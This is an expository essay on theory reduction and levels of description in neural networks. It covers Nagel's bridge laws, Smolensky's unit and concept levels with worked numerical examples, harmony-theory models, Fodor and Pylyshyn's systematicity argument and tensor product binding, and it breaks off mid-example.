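# Reduction between levels of description in neural networks, and what learning changes at each level

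## Levels of description and what it means to reduce one to another

An artificial neural network is a computing system made of many simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight. Every unit has a numerical activity, and everything the network does follows from those activities, the weights and a short formula that each unit applies to its inputs. People who study networks also describe the same network, at the same moment, as recognising coffee, following a rule of grammar or running an algorithm. How these two kinds of description relate is a recent case of an older problem in the philosophy of science, that of when one theory reduces to another.

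In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky (1988) brought that problem to neural networks. Connectionism models the mind with such networks, and Smolensky wanted to explain how its models relate to older ones built from symbols and rules. He called the description by units and weights the subconceptual level (more plainly, the unit level) and the description by concepts and rules the conceptual level (the concept level). He placed his units somewhere between neurons and concepts, and warned against reading the models as models of the brain's neurons.

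### One network, two descriptions

An illustrative network has six input units and one output unit, which signals that a drink needs careful handling. The input features below come from an example of Smolensky's, but the output unit and the weights are invented. An activity of 1 means the feature is present.

| Input unit | Weight | Cup with coffee | Cup without coffee | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
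| brown liquid with flat top surface | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| brown liquid with curved sides and bottom | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| brown liquid touching porcelain | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| hot liquid | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| upright container with a handle | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| burnt odour | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

At the unit level, the output unit multiplies each input activity by a number called a combination weight and adds up the products. It then applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum s, here f(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. For a cup with coffee, the sum is 2.0 and the output is 0.88. For an empty cup, the sum is 0.2 and the output is 0.55. Smolensky calls such networks quasi-linear because the addition is linear and only the last step is not. Larger networks put layers of hidden units between input and output, and much of their arithmetic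 works the same way.

Training improves poor outputs, such as 0.55 for an empty cup. The trainer supplies an example with its correct output, here 0, so the error is −0.55. A simple learning rule then changes each weight by a step size times the error times the activity of the input unit. With a step size of 0.5, the weight on the handle unit falls from 0.2 to −0.075. The other five weights don't change because their input units were inactive. The network's output for an empty cup improves slightly, to 0.48. Its output for a full cup also falls, from 0.88 to 0.85, even though the training example was an empty cup. Training repeats such steps over many examples, and f stays the same throughout. Fine-tuning is further training that starts from the weights of a trained network and uses a narrower set of data.

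Where is coffee in all this? No single unit stands for it. Zenon Pylyshyn, a critic of connectionism, suggested a way to find it in a debate in 1984, and Smolensky took the suggestion up: subtract the activities for a cup without coffee from those for a cup with coffee. What remains is the last column of the table, a pattern over five of the six units. At the concept level, that pattern is the network's coffee. (Smolensky admitted that the features are crude. Units in a serious model would stand for something finer, and each would take part in many patterns.)

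The result of the subtraction depends on the starting example, though. Starting from a can with coffee, or a man with coffee, gives a different pattern, and the feature "brown liquid touching porcelain" describes the coffee and cup together more than either alone. Smolensky compared the resulting patterns to a family with shared traits. They are similar enough for the network to treat them alike most of the time, but they are not identical in the way that two occurrences of the written word "coffee" are.

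We can treat the six activities as one point in a six-dimensional space, and a pattern as a direction in that space. At most six directions can be at right angles to each other there, so a network with more than six concepts must let some directions overlap. A reading along one of these directions then picks up some of the others. In a plane, for instance, three equally spaced directions are 120 degrees apart, and one unit of activity along any of them registers as −0.5 along the other two. Researchers now call this overlap superposition, though Smolensky used the same word for simply adding patterns together. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) points out that if networks store features in superposition, the place to look for them is in directions rather than in single neurons, where earlier work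 had looked.

### Deriving one theory from another

The philosopher of science Ernest Nagel worked out an account of reduction in *The Structure of Science* (1961), long before anyone applied it to networks. As Rosaler (2013) recounts in *Theory Reduction in Physics*, Nagel required that the laws of the higher-level theory follow logically from those of the lower-level one. Sometimes this needs no extra premises, because the two theories share the relevant terms. Kepler's laws of planetary motion and Newton's theory of gravitation, for example, both use distances and times. Often, however, the higher-level theory contains a term that the lower-level one lacks, and a derivation can't end in a term that its premises don't contain. Nagel therefore allowed additional premises, now known as bridge laws, that connect the two vocabularies.

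His main example is the ideal gas law, pV = nRT, which relates the pressure p, volume V and temperature T of n moles of gas, with R a constant. Newtonian mechanics has no term for temperature. What one can get from it, by treating the gas as N small hard spheres and assuming that they are evenly spread and move in all directions alike, is

pV = (2/3) N⟨K⟩,

where ⟨K⟩ is the average kinetic energy of a molecule. Now add the bridge law ⟨K⟩ = (3/2) k T, with k Boltzmann's constant. The right-hand side becomes NkT, which is nRT in other units, and the gas law follows.

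Nagel distinguished three readings of a bridge law, listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction*: it may record a connection of meaning, lay down a convention, or state an empirical fact. The temperature case shows that the choice matters. In *Is thermodynamics fundamental?*, te Vrugt, Needham and Schmitz (2022) object that the textbook identity of temperature with mean molecular kinetic energy is incorrect for a large variety of systems. One can see this difficulty without accepting their further claim that thermodynamics is a fundamental theory in its own right. A bridge law can work perfectly for a dilute gas and fail elsewhere. Nagel also required bridge laws to be well established rather than arbitrary, and this requirement applies to networks too. The rule that a certain pattern of activity counts as coffee is a bridge law, and an analyst who is free to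 choose any such rule can make many derivations succeed.

Nagel's scheme has another weakness: the derivation almost never yields the old law exactly. The assumptions about the spread and motion of the molecules are only roughly true, so mechanics gives pV ≈ (2/3) N⟨K⟩, and the bridge law turns this into pV ≈ nRT. *Confusions over Reduction and Emergence* says that Nagel's definition "proved too strict for real use". Kenneth Schaffner amended the account by accepting that what one derives is a corrected version of the old theory, and requiring that version to be strongly analogous to the original. Dizadji-Bahmani, Frigg and Hartmann (2010), in *Who's Afraid of Nagelian Reduction?*, defend the amended account and hold that the supposed difficulties either vanish on inspection or are open philosophical questions that don't refute it. That seems right about the logic, but the account now depends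 heavily on what "strongly analogous" means, and Rosaler complains that nobody has said which quantities must agree, or in what circumstances.

Paul Churchland used the same observation to develop a different account, in which the lower-level theory yields an image of the old theory. The image is written entirely in the lower-level vocabulary, so the derivation needs no bridge laws. In the gas example, the image is the approximate equation with ⟨K⟩ in it. One then compares the image with the old theory to see how similar they are. PhilPapers, an index of philosophical research, dates the proposal to 1979 and describes it as a continuum from strong to weak reduction. At the strong end, the old theory survives nearly intact, with its terms matched to new ones. At the weak end, the likeness is so poor that it makes more sense to call the old theory false.

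Physicists tend to recover an old theory from a new one by taking some quantity in the new theory to a limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intertheory Relations in Physics* explains that philosophers say the old theory reduces to the new one, while physicists say the new theory reduces to the old one in a limit. The philosophers' usage suits neural networks, because the concept level is the one that needs to be derived.

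Time dilation is the simplest case. According to special relativity, if a clock at rest measures a time t between two events, an observer moving past it at speed v measures t/√(1 − v²/c²), where c is the speed of light. As c goes to infinity, the two times become equal, as Newton supposed. Because c is finite, the limit is used in practice to judge the error in Newton's answer. At an airliner's speed of 250 metres per second, the error is less than one part in a trillion. At a tenth of the speed of light it is half a per cent, and at half the speed of light it is more than 13 per cent. Classical mechanics works well for the airliner because v/c is small, and we can use relativity to calculate how small v/c must be for a given accuracy.

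### Four relations between levels

A higher-level description can relate to a lower-level one in several ways, and much of the argument about neural networks depends on distinguishing these ways.

Isomorphism is the tightest relation between two levels of description. The laws at both levels have exactly the same form once the states of one level are translated into states of the other. Smolensky's example is a network with the nonlinear function removed, which greatly limits what it can compute. In such a network, patterns influence one another through the same kind of weighted sum as units do.

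When a lower level implements a higher one exactly, the higher-level description is always accurate, even if the two levels take different forms. A spreadsheet adds decimal numbers, while the chip running it performs thousands of small operations on binary digits. Every step of the addition still follows the spreadsheet's rules, so we can predict the results without considering the chip.

When a reduction is approximate, the upper-level laws are only nearly true, or true only under certain conditions, and exact prediction requires the lower-level description. Smolensky compares this to the relation between classical and quantum mechanics.

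Replacement happens when the likeness fails altogether. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives two examples. Chemists dropped phlogiston when the oxygen theory explained burning, and no one derives the laws of phlogiston as approximately true. Similarly, the idea of mental illness replaced that of demonic possession. Eliminativism, in the philosophy of mind, is the view that some of our ordinary talk about thoughts and concepts will also be replaced.

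Calling a relation between levels approximate is not very informative without a map from lower-level states to higher-level ones, the conditions under which the higher-level law holds, and the size of the tolerated error. Rosaler's proposal requires such a map, usually valid only in a restricted domain, and covers the conditions but not the error. It applies to individual models that evolve by a deterministic rule, and Smolensky described his networks as systems of much this kind.

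The coffee network shows why all three matter. With the original weights, the coffee pattern contributes 1.8 to the output unit's sum, which suggests a concept-level law that coffee in any vessel raises the sum by 1.8. This is exact for hot coffee in a porcelain cup. In a steel mug with a handle, the porcelain feature is missing, so the contribution is 1.5 and the output is 0.85, while the law predicts 0.88. For iced coffee in the porcelain cup, the contribution is 0.9 and the output is 0.75, while the law still predicts 0.88. With a tolerance of 0.05, the law is approximately true for hot drinks in mugs and cups, but not if iced coffee is included. Without stated conditions and a tolerance, the claim that the law is approximately true can't be checked.

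Researchers in other fields have independently reached the same requirement. In *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems*, Pérez-Reche (2026) asks when a simpler model can replace one with interactions among three or more elements. His answer depends on which models are allowed, what they must reproduce and how much error is tolerated. In one example, a model of three magnetic spins, each +1 or −1, includes a term that multiplies all three together. If the only permitted states are those in which the spins add up to 1, their product is always −1, so the three-way interaction becomes a constant. Restricting the conditions can thus make a reduction exact. He also warns that the less a simpler model has to reproduce, the more easily it succeeds and the less one learns from its success.

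### Marr's levels are a different thing

The vision scientist David Marr also distinguished levels of description, and He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) want researchers to apply his scheme to artificial networks. They explain it with a cash register. The computational level describes what the register does, which is addition. The algorithmic level describes how it represents numbers and the steps by which it adds them, for instance in decimal, starting with the least significant digit and carrying. The implementation level describes the physical device that performs the steps, which could be made of gears or silicon.

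Marr's levels are three questions about one system, and the distinction between units and concepts doesn't match the divisions between them. Vilas and colleagues note that one can describe a mechanism in more or less detail, from single neurons to whole circuits and modules, while staying within Marr's level of implementation, and they treat this choice of detail as independent of his levels. The same weights will run on different chips, so the unit level isn't hardware in the sense of the cash-register example, and Smolensky considers how the units are built irrelevant to the model. He and colleagues nevertheless classify questions about units and layers as implementation, which is a reasonable working convention but can easily cause confusion. A concept-level description may be an algorithm in Marr's sense or a looser regularity, like the one about coffee and the number 1.8. Marr's scheme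 also doesn't specify how much error is acceptable in passing from one level to another.

Smolensky asked, "Does the complete formal account of cognition lie at the conceptual level?" He answered that it lies at the unit level, but that concept-level laws can still be approximately true because units add up their inputs linearly and learning generally changes only the weights in those sums. On the implementation view, a network can carry out a concept-level algorithm exactly, and researchers now look for such algorithms by intervening on a network's internal states and checking whether the algorithm predicts the effects. Eliminativists hold that a network's knowledge is spread over its weights in a way that leaves no concept-level laws to derive, even approximate ones.

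## The view that concept-level laws approximate unit-level laws

Smolensky expected a concept-level description of a network to be a good approximation when the network models a person consciously following a rule. He expected only a crude approximation when the network models intuition, by which he meant fluent processing that no longer goes through rules.

To explain this, Smolensky imagined three physical systems: a brain carrying out a mental process, a machine running a connectionist model of that process, and an ordinary computer running a symbolic program for it, made of explicit rules over symbols that stand for concepts. The table below shows how accurately one can describe each system at each level. It had already appeared in *On the Connectionist Reduction of Conscious Rule Interpretation* (Smolensky, 1987), a year before the longer article.

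| Level of description | Brain | Connectionist network | Symbolic program |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| concept level, intuition | ? | rough approximation | exact |
| concept level, conscious rule-following | ? | good approximation | exact |
| unit level | good approximation | exact | – |
| neural level | exact | – | – |

The question marks are his. He also warned that the good approximation in the brain column was a goal for future research and might turn out to be only rough.

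The table rests on the principle that, to predict behaviour exactly, one needs to go down only to the highest level that has an exact description. That is the concept level for a symbolic program and the unit level for a network. Even the most careful concept-level account of a network will therefore predict some of its behaviour incorrectly.

Smolensky proposed that a network could store a sentence of the form "if this condition holds, do that" as a pattern of activity. When the situation matches the first half, the network's memory fills in the rest, and its language processing carries out the action. The network retrieves only one rule at a time, and the rule's pattern has to stay stable while this happens, so for a while something in the activity corresponds to the rule. This is why concept-level laws should approximate rule-following better than intuition. After enough practice, the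 weights produce the output from the input before the slower process can retrieve even the first rule, and no stable pattern of that kind forms any more. This was a plan for future models. Smolensky admitted that nobody could yet build the language processing it needs, and most connectionist systems of the time didn't use rules in this way.

Smolensky (1987), in *Connectionist AI, Symbolic AI, and the Brain*, drew a similar division by timescale. A network settles once within roughly 100 milliseconds, using all its weights in parallel. Over several seconds, as in solving a problem, it settles many times in a row, and step-by-step rules describe the coarse structure of this process fairly well. The weights take about a minute to change appreciably.

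### The comparison with physics

Smolensky compared the concept-level theory of a network to classical mechanics and the unit-level theory to quantum mechanics. In his view, the concept-level theory is an approximation, and the unit-level theory should explain where it holds, in what respects, and why. He contrasted this with an ordinary computer, where each higher level is exact, as when a spreadsheet runs on a chip.

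He also used an idea from the philosopher John Haugeland to distinguish the two kinds of explanation. An explanation of a game-playing program stays in the terms of the game, with one part that generates possible moves and another that evaluates them. An explanation of a network switches to units that don't stand for moves, much as an explanation of heat switches to molecules.

Physics sets a demanding standard here, because physicists can say when classical mechanics works. According to Ehrenfest's theorem, the average momentum of a quantum particle changes at a rate equal to the average force on it. Newton's law, applied to the particle's average position, would instead use the force at that position. These two forces are equal if the force varies linearly with position, as it does for an ideal spring. They are nearly equal if the particle's range of positions is so narrow that the force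 is close to linear across it. Smolensky didn't mention the theorem, but his argument about networks has a similar structure.

### The argument from linear sums

The argument takes up a single paragraph in section 9.3 of the 1988 article, and it goes like this:

1. If a network is purely linear, its concept level obeys laws of exactly the same form as its unit level.
2. Linear networks can't compute very much, and most interesting networks are nonlinear. But most of these are quasi-linear, so each unit still begins by taking a weighted sum.
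3. What is specific to the problem in such a network sits in the combination weights, which belong to the linear part.
4. When a network learns, it is generally only these weights that change.
5. So, although the two levels aren't isomorphic, "there are senses in which" the concept level approximately obeys laws similar to those of the unit level.

(The 1987 version has "nearly all" networks as quasi-linear where the 1988 one has "most".)

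Smolensky's argument concludes that concepts excite and inhibit one another through weighted connections, just as units do. Elsewhere in the article, he argued that a network described at a higher level can also look as if it were applying symbolic rules, such as a medical program's rule to suspect infection if there is a fever, but those rules are a different kind of law. Psychologists already had models with one node for each concept and weighted connections between the nodes, and used them to study letter perception and speech production. Smolensky thought the argument showed how those models could fit with networks in which no single unit stands for a concept.

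For the details, Smolensky referred readers to his chapter "Neural and Conceptual Interpretation of PDP Models" in the second volume of Rumelhart and McClelland's *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986). The 1988 paragraph does not include the proof for linear networks or list the "senses" it mentions. The reconstruction below is based on that paragraph and adds a small example.

Take a network with n units. Write their activities as a column of numbers h, and the weights as a matrix W, which is a square table of numbers. If the network is linear, the activities at the next step are

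h′ = Wh.

Now suppose there are also n concepts, each with its own pattern of activity, and put those patterns side by side as the columns of a matrix P. If the concepts are present with strengths c, the activities are h = Pc, because the patterns simply add up in proportion to their strengths. Smolensky compared this to the way waves add. As long as no pattern is a mixture of the others, one can also work backwards from the activities to the strengths, with c = P⁻¹h. Putting these together gives

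c′ = P⁻¹h′ = P⁻¹Wh = (P⁻¹WP)c.

This law has the same form as the first, with P⁻¹WP in place of W. The entries of P⁻¹WP are the weights between concepts.

For example, suppose each of two units keeps 0.8 of its own activity and receives 0.2 of the other's, so that W = [[0.8, 0.2], [0.2, 0.8]]. One concept has the pattern (1, 1) and the other has the pattern (1, −1). The state (1, 0) is half the first pattern plus half the second, so the concept strengths are (0.5, 0.5). At the unit level, the next state is (0.8, 0.2), which is 0.5 of the first pattern plus 0.3 of the second. The concept-level law gives exactly the same strengths without using the unit activities. Its matrix, P⁻¹WP, has 1 and 0.6 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the first concept keeps its strength of 0.5 and the second falls to 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

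The proof requires as many concepts as units. With fewer concepts, the law holds only if the weights always turn a mixture of concept patterns into activity that is also a mixture of concept patterns. With more concepts than units, different mixtures of concepts can produce the same activities, so the strengths c are not uniquely defined.

### What the nonlinear step does

Now let each unit pass its sum through tanh, an S-shaped function that leaves small numbers almost unchanged and squashes large ones towards 1 or −1. In the example, the sums of 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.664 and 0.197. This state translates into concept strengths of 0.431 and 0.233.

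A concept-level law of the same form would apply tanh to the concepts' own sums, 0.5 and 0.3. This gives 0.462 and 0.291, which are too high by about 7 per cent for the first concept and 25 per cent for the second. The table repeats the calculation with the input ten times smaller and ten times larger.

| Starting activities | True concept strengths | Strengths from the concept-level law | Error |
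| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0.1, 0) | 0.04991 and 0.02992 | 0.04996 and 0.02999 | 0.1% and 0.25% |
| (1, 0) | 0.431 and 0.233 | 0.462 and 0.291 | 7% and 25% |
| (10, 0) | 0.982 and 0.018 | 1.000 and 0.995 | 2% and a factor of 55 |

In the last row, both units end up close to 1, so the state is almost purely the first pattern and the second concept has almost disappeared. The concept-level law predicts that the second concept is still at nearly full strength.

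The trouble is that tanh acts on each unit separately, while each unit carries a mixture of both concepts. Call the concepts' sums a and b. The units' sums are then a + b and a − b. For small numbers, tanh(x) is close to x − x³/3. If we put the two units' sums into this formula and translate the result back, the strength of the first concept comes out as

a − a³/3 − ab².

The concept-level law gives a − a³/3. This captures how each concept is squashed on its own but omits the term ab², which is the effect of the second concept on the first. The missing term is a fraction b² of a, and the corresponding fraction for the second concept is a². With a = 0.5 and b = 0.3, this predicts errors of 9 per cent for the first concept and 25 per cent for the second, close to the true errors. If the inputs are a tenth as large, the errors are about a hundred times smaller.

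In mathematical terms, going from units to concepts is a change of basis, which preserves the form of weighted sums but not of functions applied coordinate by coordinate, such as tanh.

The unit-level law carries over exactly to the concept level if every unit belongs to the pattern of exactly one concept, with activity 1 in that pattern, because no unit then mixes two concepts. Smolensky was interested in the opposite case, where each unit takes part in many patterns. An exception more useful to him is that the missing term ab² is zero when b is zero, so in this network the concept-level law is exact whenever only one concept is active, however strongly.

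We could also write an exact law for the concepts in the nonlinear network, c′ = P⁻¹tanh(WPc). But this law just translates the concepts into unit activities, applies the unit-level law and translates the result back, so using it still requires knowing about the units.

Errors can also build up when a network applies such a step repeatedly. If we start from (1, 0) and use the concept-level law for two steps instead of one, the errors are about 8 and 48 per cent.

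### Whether the conclusion follows

The premises about weights do establish something. Whatever values training gives to W, the matrix P⁻¹WP is their exact counterpart between concepts. This explains why a concept-level law might have the *form* that Smolensky gave it. If networks stored what they learned in the shape of the nonlinear function instead, no such translation would be available. (Training can also alter which patterns stand for which concepts, so learning may affect the concept-level law in more than one way.)

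Smolensky's premises don't establish that the law is approximately true. All three rows of the table use the same weights, patterns and nonlinear function, and in all three the problem-specific part of the network is in the weights. Yet the error ranges from a fraction of a per cent to a factor of 55. It depends on how large the sums are compared with the range over which tanh is nearly straight, and on how strongly different concepts are active together. Smolensky's premises include neither factor.

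One could add a premise that the sums are small, but a network whose sums always stay in the nearly straight part of tanh is close to linear throughout. Such a network gains little from having many layers, because a stack of purely linear layers can't do more than a single linear layer (the product of several matrices is just another matrix). The approximation is therefore most accurate in networks that resemble linear ones, which Smolensky moved on from because they can't compute enough.

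This doesn't refute the view. A network could have large sums and still keep strongly active concepts apart most of the time, or it could rely on the nonlinearity in only a few places. A concept-level law might then be accurate for most of what the network does. The form of the equations can't settle whether trained networks are like this, or whether their weights hold everything the networks learn. Both questions require studying the networks themselves.

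Section 9.3 seems to give a good reason to look for concept-level laws of a certain form, but no reason yet to expect a small error. Smolensky's phrase "there are senses in which" is cautious enough to be consistent with this, but it doesn't commit him to much until someone specifies the senses.

### Rooms as peaks in a landscape

The 1988 article also describes two working models that reach the concept level through harmony theory, which Smolensky had developed in the preceding years. Neither model depends on the argument about linear sums.

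Harmony theory treats each connection as a soft constraint. A positive weight between two units favours states in which both are active, and a negative weight disfavours them. Harmony measures how well a state of the whole network satisfies these constraints, given the input. In a simple version, one multiplies the activities of each connected pair of units by the weight between them and adds up the results.

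Suppose, for instance, that three units stand for an oven, a coffee pot and a computer in a room, with activity 1 for present and 0 for absent. Let the weights, which are invented for this example, be 2 between oven and coffee pot, −1 between oven and computer, and 0.5 between coffee pot and computer. If we know that there is an oven, then adding only the coffee pot gives a harmony of 2, adding only the computer gives −1, adding both gives 1.5 and adding neither gives 0. The best state therefore has a coffee pot and no computer. The positive weight between coffee pot and computer is a soft constraint because the stronger negative weight between oven and computer can override it.

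Rumelhart, Smolensky, McClelland and Hinton built a network of this kind in 1986 with 40 features. They asked people to describe imagined rooms using features such as whether the room has a window or a toilet, and computed the connections from the statistics of the answers. When the input specifies a ceiling and an oven, the network settles into a state that also includes a coffee cup and a coffee pot, but no fireplace or computer. It gets there by moving to states of higher and higher harmony.

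Harmony is like the height of a landscape over all the possible states. One peak is a typical bathroom, another is a typical office, and the other kinds of room that people described have their own peaks. No unit stands for a bathroom. A bathroom without a bathtub is a point next to the bathroom peak and distinctly lower.

In symbolic AI, a programmer would write a "schema" for bathrooms, a data structure with slots to fill in and default values for anything unspecified. In the network, the slopes around the peak serve the same purpose. Moving uphill from a state with several bathroom features adds the others, so they act as defaults. The best value for one feature can also depend on another feature, which is awkward to write into a symbolic schema. Smolensky called such descriptions informal and approximate, and allowed that one might consider them merely metaphorical. He gave no conditions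 under which a written bathroom schema would match the network's inferences, and no measure of how far they diverge.

### A network that obeys Ohm's law

The other model, which Riley and Smolensky described in 1984, is more precise. It solves problems about one simple electric circuit, such as how the voltages change when a particular resistance increases.

Feature units represent the state of the circuit. One group represents whether the current has gone up, gone down or stayed the same, and other groups do the same for the voltages and other quantities. A second set of units, called knowledge atoms, represents combinations that the laws of circuits allow. Ohm's law, V = IR, relates the voltage V to the current I and the resistance R. Each of the three can go up, go down or stay the same, which makes 27 combinations, and the law permits 13 of them. For example, if the current goes up and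 the resistance stays the same, the voltage must go up. Each atom is connected to the features in its combination, and they influence each other. Ohm's law is spread over many atoms, and no single unit or connection contains it.

To answer a question, the network holds the given features fixed and updates the other units hundreds of times. The updates are partly random at first, and the randomness falls to zero as the computation proceeds. This procedure, called simulated annealing, can help the network escape minor peaks in the landscape. From time to time, a group of units settles on one part of the answer. Smolensky reports that this happens in essentially the same order as the steps of a symbolic program that repeatedly applies rules to known facts to derive new ones.

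If the problem is well posed, exactly one of the highest peaks is compatible with the given features, and Smolensky proved that the network reaches it given unlimited time. The network then always gives the answer that Ohm's law and Kirchhoff's laws require. With less time, it is more likely to give a wrong answer. If the problem gives too little information, several of the highest peaks are compatible with it, and the network ends up at one of them. If the problem is contradictory, none of them is compatible, and the network moves towards a state that satisfies as many of the constraints as possible.

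In Smolensky's physical analogy, the network looks Newtonian under the right conditions, but outside them it turns out to have been a quantum system all along. He called the circuit laws the network's competence theory because they describe which answers it gives under ideal conditions. The equations of the units are its performance theory, which covers everything else. His later paper *Symbolic functions from neural computation* makes much the same division and reports on a research programme that aims to compute functions over symbols by neural means.

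This approximate reduction is far better specified than the argument about linear sums. It identifies which features correspond to which quantities, has definite conditions, and has a limit in which the higher-level laws become exact. The 1988 article doesn't give the rate at which the error falls as the network gets more time, but one could measure this by running the model.

The circuit model gives the general view only limited support, because Riley and Smolensky built in its expertise instead of having the network learn it. They gave it atoms for only the lawful combinations, so it isn't surprising that the highest peaks are lawful states of the circuit. The room network's weights were likewise calculated from survey statistics. Both models therefore show that a network of soft constraints can have useful concept-level descriptions, but they leave open whether training tends to produce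 such networks. The circuit model also avoids the main difficulty in the tanh example, because current and voltage each have their own group of feature units. Their values are therefore easy to read off the network, and the concepts don't interfere by sharing units.

### What "approximately true" could mean

The philosophers Louise Antony and Joseph Levine raised a more basic objection in a commentary printed with Smolensky's article. Symbolic theories are used to predict what people will do, but they also describe the mind as containing representations with parts, and mental processes that operate on those parts. Antony and Levine argued that if Smolensky is right, a network has no such representations or processes, so it is unclear what it would mean to call a symbolic theory approximately true of it.

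They considered several ways a theory might be approximately true. It might idealise a real mechanism that sometimes goes wrong because of the material it is made of, or it might correctly describe one part of a larger system. They thought Smolensky could use neither answer, since both require the symbolic mechanism to exist. He could say only that the theory gets the relation between inputs and outputs roughly right, and in their view this isn't enough to make it an approximately true account of how the mind works.

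The objection has little force against laws of the kind that section 9.3 describes. The strength of a concept's pattern is a real quantity in the network, and the law predicts how it will change from one step to the next. We can compare this prediction with what happens inside the network, as in the tanh example, without looking at outputs. The circuit model also goes a little beyond inputs and outputs, because its larger commitments occur in roughly the order that a symbolic program would follow.

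The objection has more force against symbolic theories proper. They require representations with parts, which is much more than an order of events, and the argument from linear sums does not show that patterns of activity have parts of the right kind. A pattern for "the dog chased the cat" would have to differ from one for "the cat chased the dog" in a way that later processing could use, but adding the patterns for the three words gives the same total for both. Smolensky also worked on this problem, using a method based on tensor products.

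Smolensky didn't expect the concept level to form a single, unified theory. His higher-level descriptions include rules, schemata and weighted connections between concepts, and he took this variety as a sign that they are approximations, each capturing a different aspect of the same system. He thought the unified theory was at the unit level. But he rejected the idea that connectionism should therefore replace symbolic theories. He wrote that a successful lower-level theory usually enriches the theories above it, explains where they succeed and fail, and fills in what they leave out.

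## The view that a network implements an exact algorithm

Smolensky thought that a network's exact laws are at the unit level and that concept-level laws are approximations. A rival view accepts the unit-level description but holds that the higher-level laws are just as exact. On this view, a network carries out a symbolic algorithm much as a chip carries out a spreadsheet's addition.

The best-known case for it dates from 1988, the year of Smolensky's own article. Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, argued that thought requires symbols with parts, so a network that thinks must build such symbols out of its units. (Jerry Fodor was a philosopher of mind, and Pylyshyn is the critic who suggested subtracting one cup from another to find coffee.)

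### Thoughts with parts

Fodor and Pylyshyn call a model of the mind Classical if it makes two claims. One is that complex mental representations contain simpler ones as parts, and that the meaning of the whole depends on what the parts mean and how they are arranged. The other is that mental processes respond to this structure.

Their simplest example is the inference from "A and B" to "A". Whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears on a Classical machine's tape, the machine writes P. The same rule takes it from "C and D" to "C". In a simple connectionist machine, one node stands for "A and B", another stands for "A", and activity flows from the first to the second. The first node has no parts, although its label does. Getting from "C and D" to "C" takes another connection, and a machine could easily have one connection without the other.

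In their view, spreading each node over many units doesn't change this. A pattern over a thousand units has a thousand parts, but unless those parts are themselves representations, the pattern is as simple as a single node in the sense that matters here.

Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that thought needs this kind of structure mainly because it is systematic, meaning that the ability to think some thoughts comes with the ability to think certain others. Someone who learned English from a phrase book could know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, but native speakers are never like that. Nobody understands "John loves the girl" without also understanding "the girl loves John", and, they argue, nobody can think one of these thoughts without being able to think the other. They expected the same of animals, and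 thought it would be very strange if an animal could learn to choose the picture with the square larger than the triangle but could never learn to choose the one with the triangle larger than the square.

People who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. This is expected if both thoughts consist of the same parts in a different arrangement, but it is a coincidence if each is a separate pattern with no parts. Connectionists could try to describe the first thought with features such as "John as the one who loves" and "the girl as the one loved". Fodor and Pylyshyn considered this and replied that if a feature for John as lover has no parts, it is no more closely related to a feature for John as beloved than to the feature "has a handle".

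This leaves connectionists with a dilemma. If their networks lack symbols with parts, connectionists can't explain systematicity. If the networks have such symbols, the networks implement a Classical system, and the laws of thought are the laws of that system.

Corbi (1993), in *Classical and Connectionist Models*, points out that the argument is an inference to the best explanation, so it holds only while nobody has a better explanation. Its premise is also partly empirical. Fodor and Pylyshyn admit that it is uncertain exactly how systematic natural languages are, and idioms are an exception because knowing what "kicked" and "bucket" mean doesn't help much with "kicked the bucket". But the basic observation about John and the girl is hard to deny, and a theory of networks needs to explain it.

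### Levels that need not look alike

Smolensky tried to show, with his argument from linear sums, that concepts influence one another in much the same way as units do. Fodor and Pylyshyn saw no reason to want this. They wrote that the structure of a higher level is rarely similar to that of a lower one. Rocks consist of protons and other particles, but a theory of rocks doesn't look like a theory of protons. Their example from computing is the VAX, a common computer of the time. It is a network in which spreading excitation changes the state of threshold elements, yet it executes a program at the level where it handles representations.

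Fodor had already argued, in *Special Sciences* (1974), that higher-level laws can hold across very different physical systems. Economics has laws about money, but money can be coins, banknotes or strings of shells, which have no interesting physical property in common. A bridge law of Nagel's kind would have to connect "money" to an open-ended list of physical things. This is the argument from multiple realisation. Similarly, computers from different manufacturers can run the same program. Two neural networks trained from different random weights could also run the same algorithm, and a description of the algorithm would then capture something that neither set of weights reveals by itself.

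Multiple realisation is a good reason not to expect higher-level laws to be stated in terms of a network's units, but it doesn't show that those laws are exact. The ideal gas law applies to both helium and nitrogen, whose molecules are quite different, but is only approximately true of them.

Fodor and Pylyshyn reconcile exact laws with inexact behaviour in a different way. People struggle with sentences like "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", although the grammar allows them. According to Fodor and Pylyshyn, our knowledge of the grammar has no such limit, but we apply it with limited memory and attention. As evidence, they note that people often do better with more time or with pencil and paper. They similarly explain graded and noisy behaviour as the result of exact rules running on an imperfect medium. This is reasonable when there is independent evidence about the medium's limits.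 Without it, one could blame any wrong prediction on the medium, and the claim that a network implements a given algorithm would be impossible to refute.

### Binding a word to a position

According to Fodor and Pylyshyn, there were no serious proposals in 1988 for putting symbols with parts into a connectionist network. Smolensky proposed one in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990), and says the work began as a response to their attack.

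His method describes a structure as a set of roles, such as "first word" and "second word", and a set of fillers that occupy them. Each role and each filler has its own vector, a list of numbers. To bind a filler f to a role r, one multiplies every number in f by every number in r, which gives the tensor product f ⊗ r. The sum of these products represents the whole structure.

For example, a house boat is a boat and a boat house is a house, so a network that handles both phrases has to keep track of word order. Let the fillers and roles have these invented vectors:

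- house = (2, 1) and boat = (1, 3)
- first = (1, 1) and second = (1, −1)

Adding the vectors for the two words gives (3, 4) in either order, which is the problem that "the dog chased the cat" posed earlier. With binding, "house boat" becomes

house ⊗ first + boat ⊗ second = [[2, 2], [1, 1]] + [[1, −1], [3, −3]] = [[3, 1], [4, −2]].

The same calculation for "boat house" gives [[3, −1], [4, 2]]. The four numbers are the activities of four units, and the two phrases now have different patterns.

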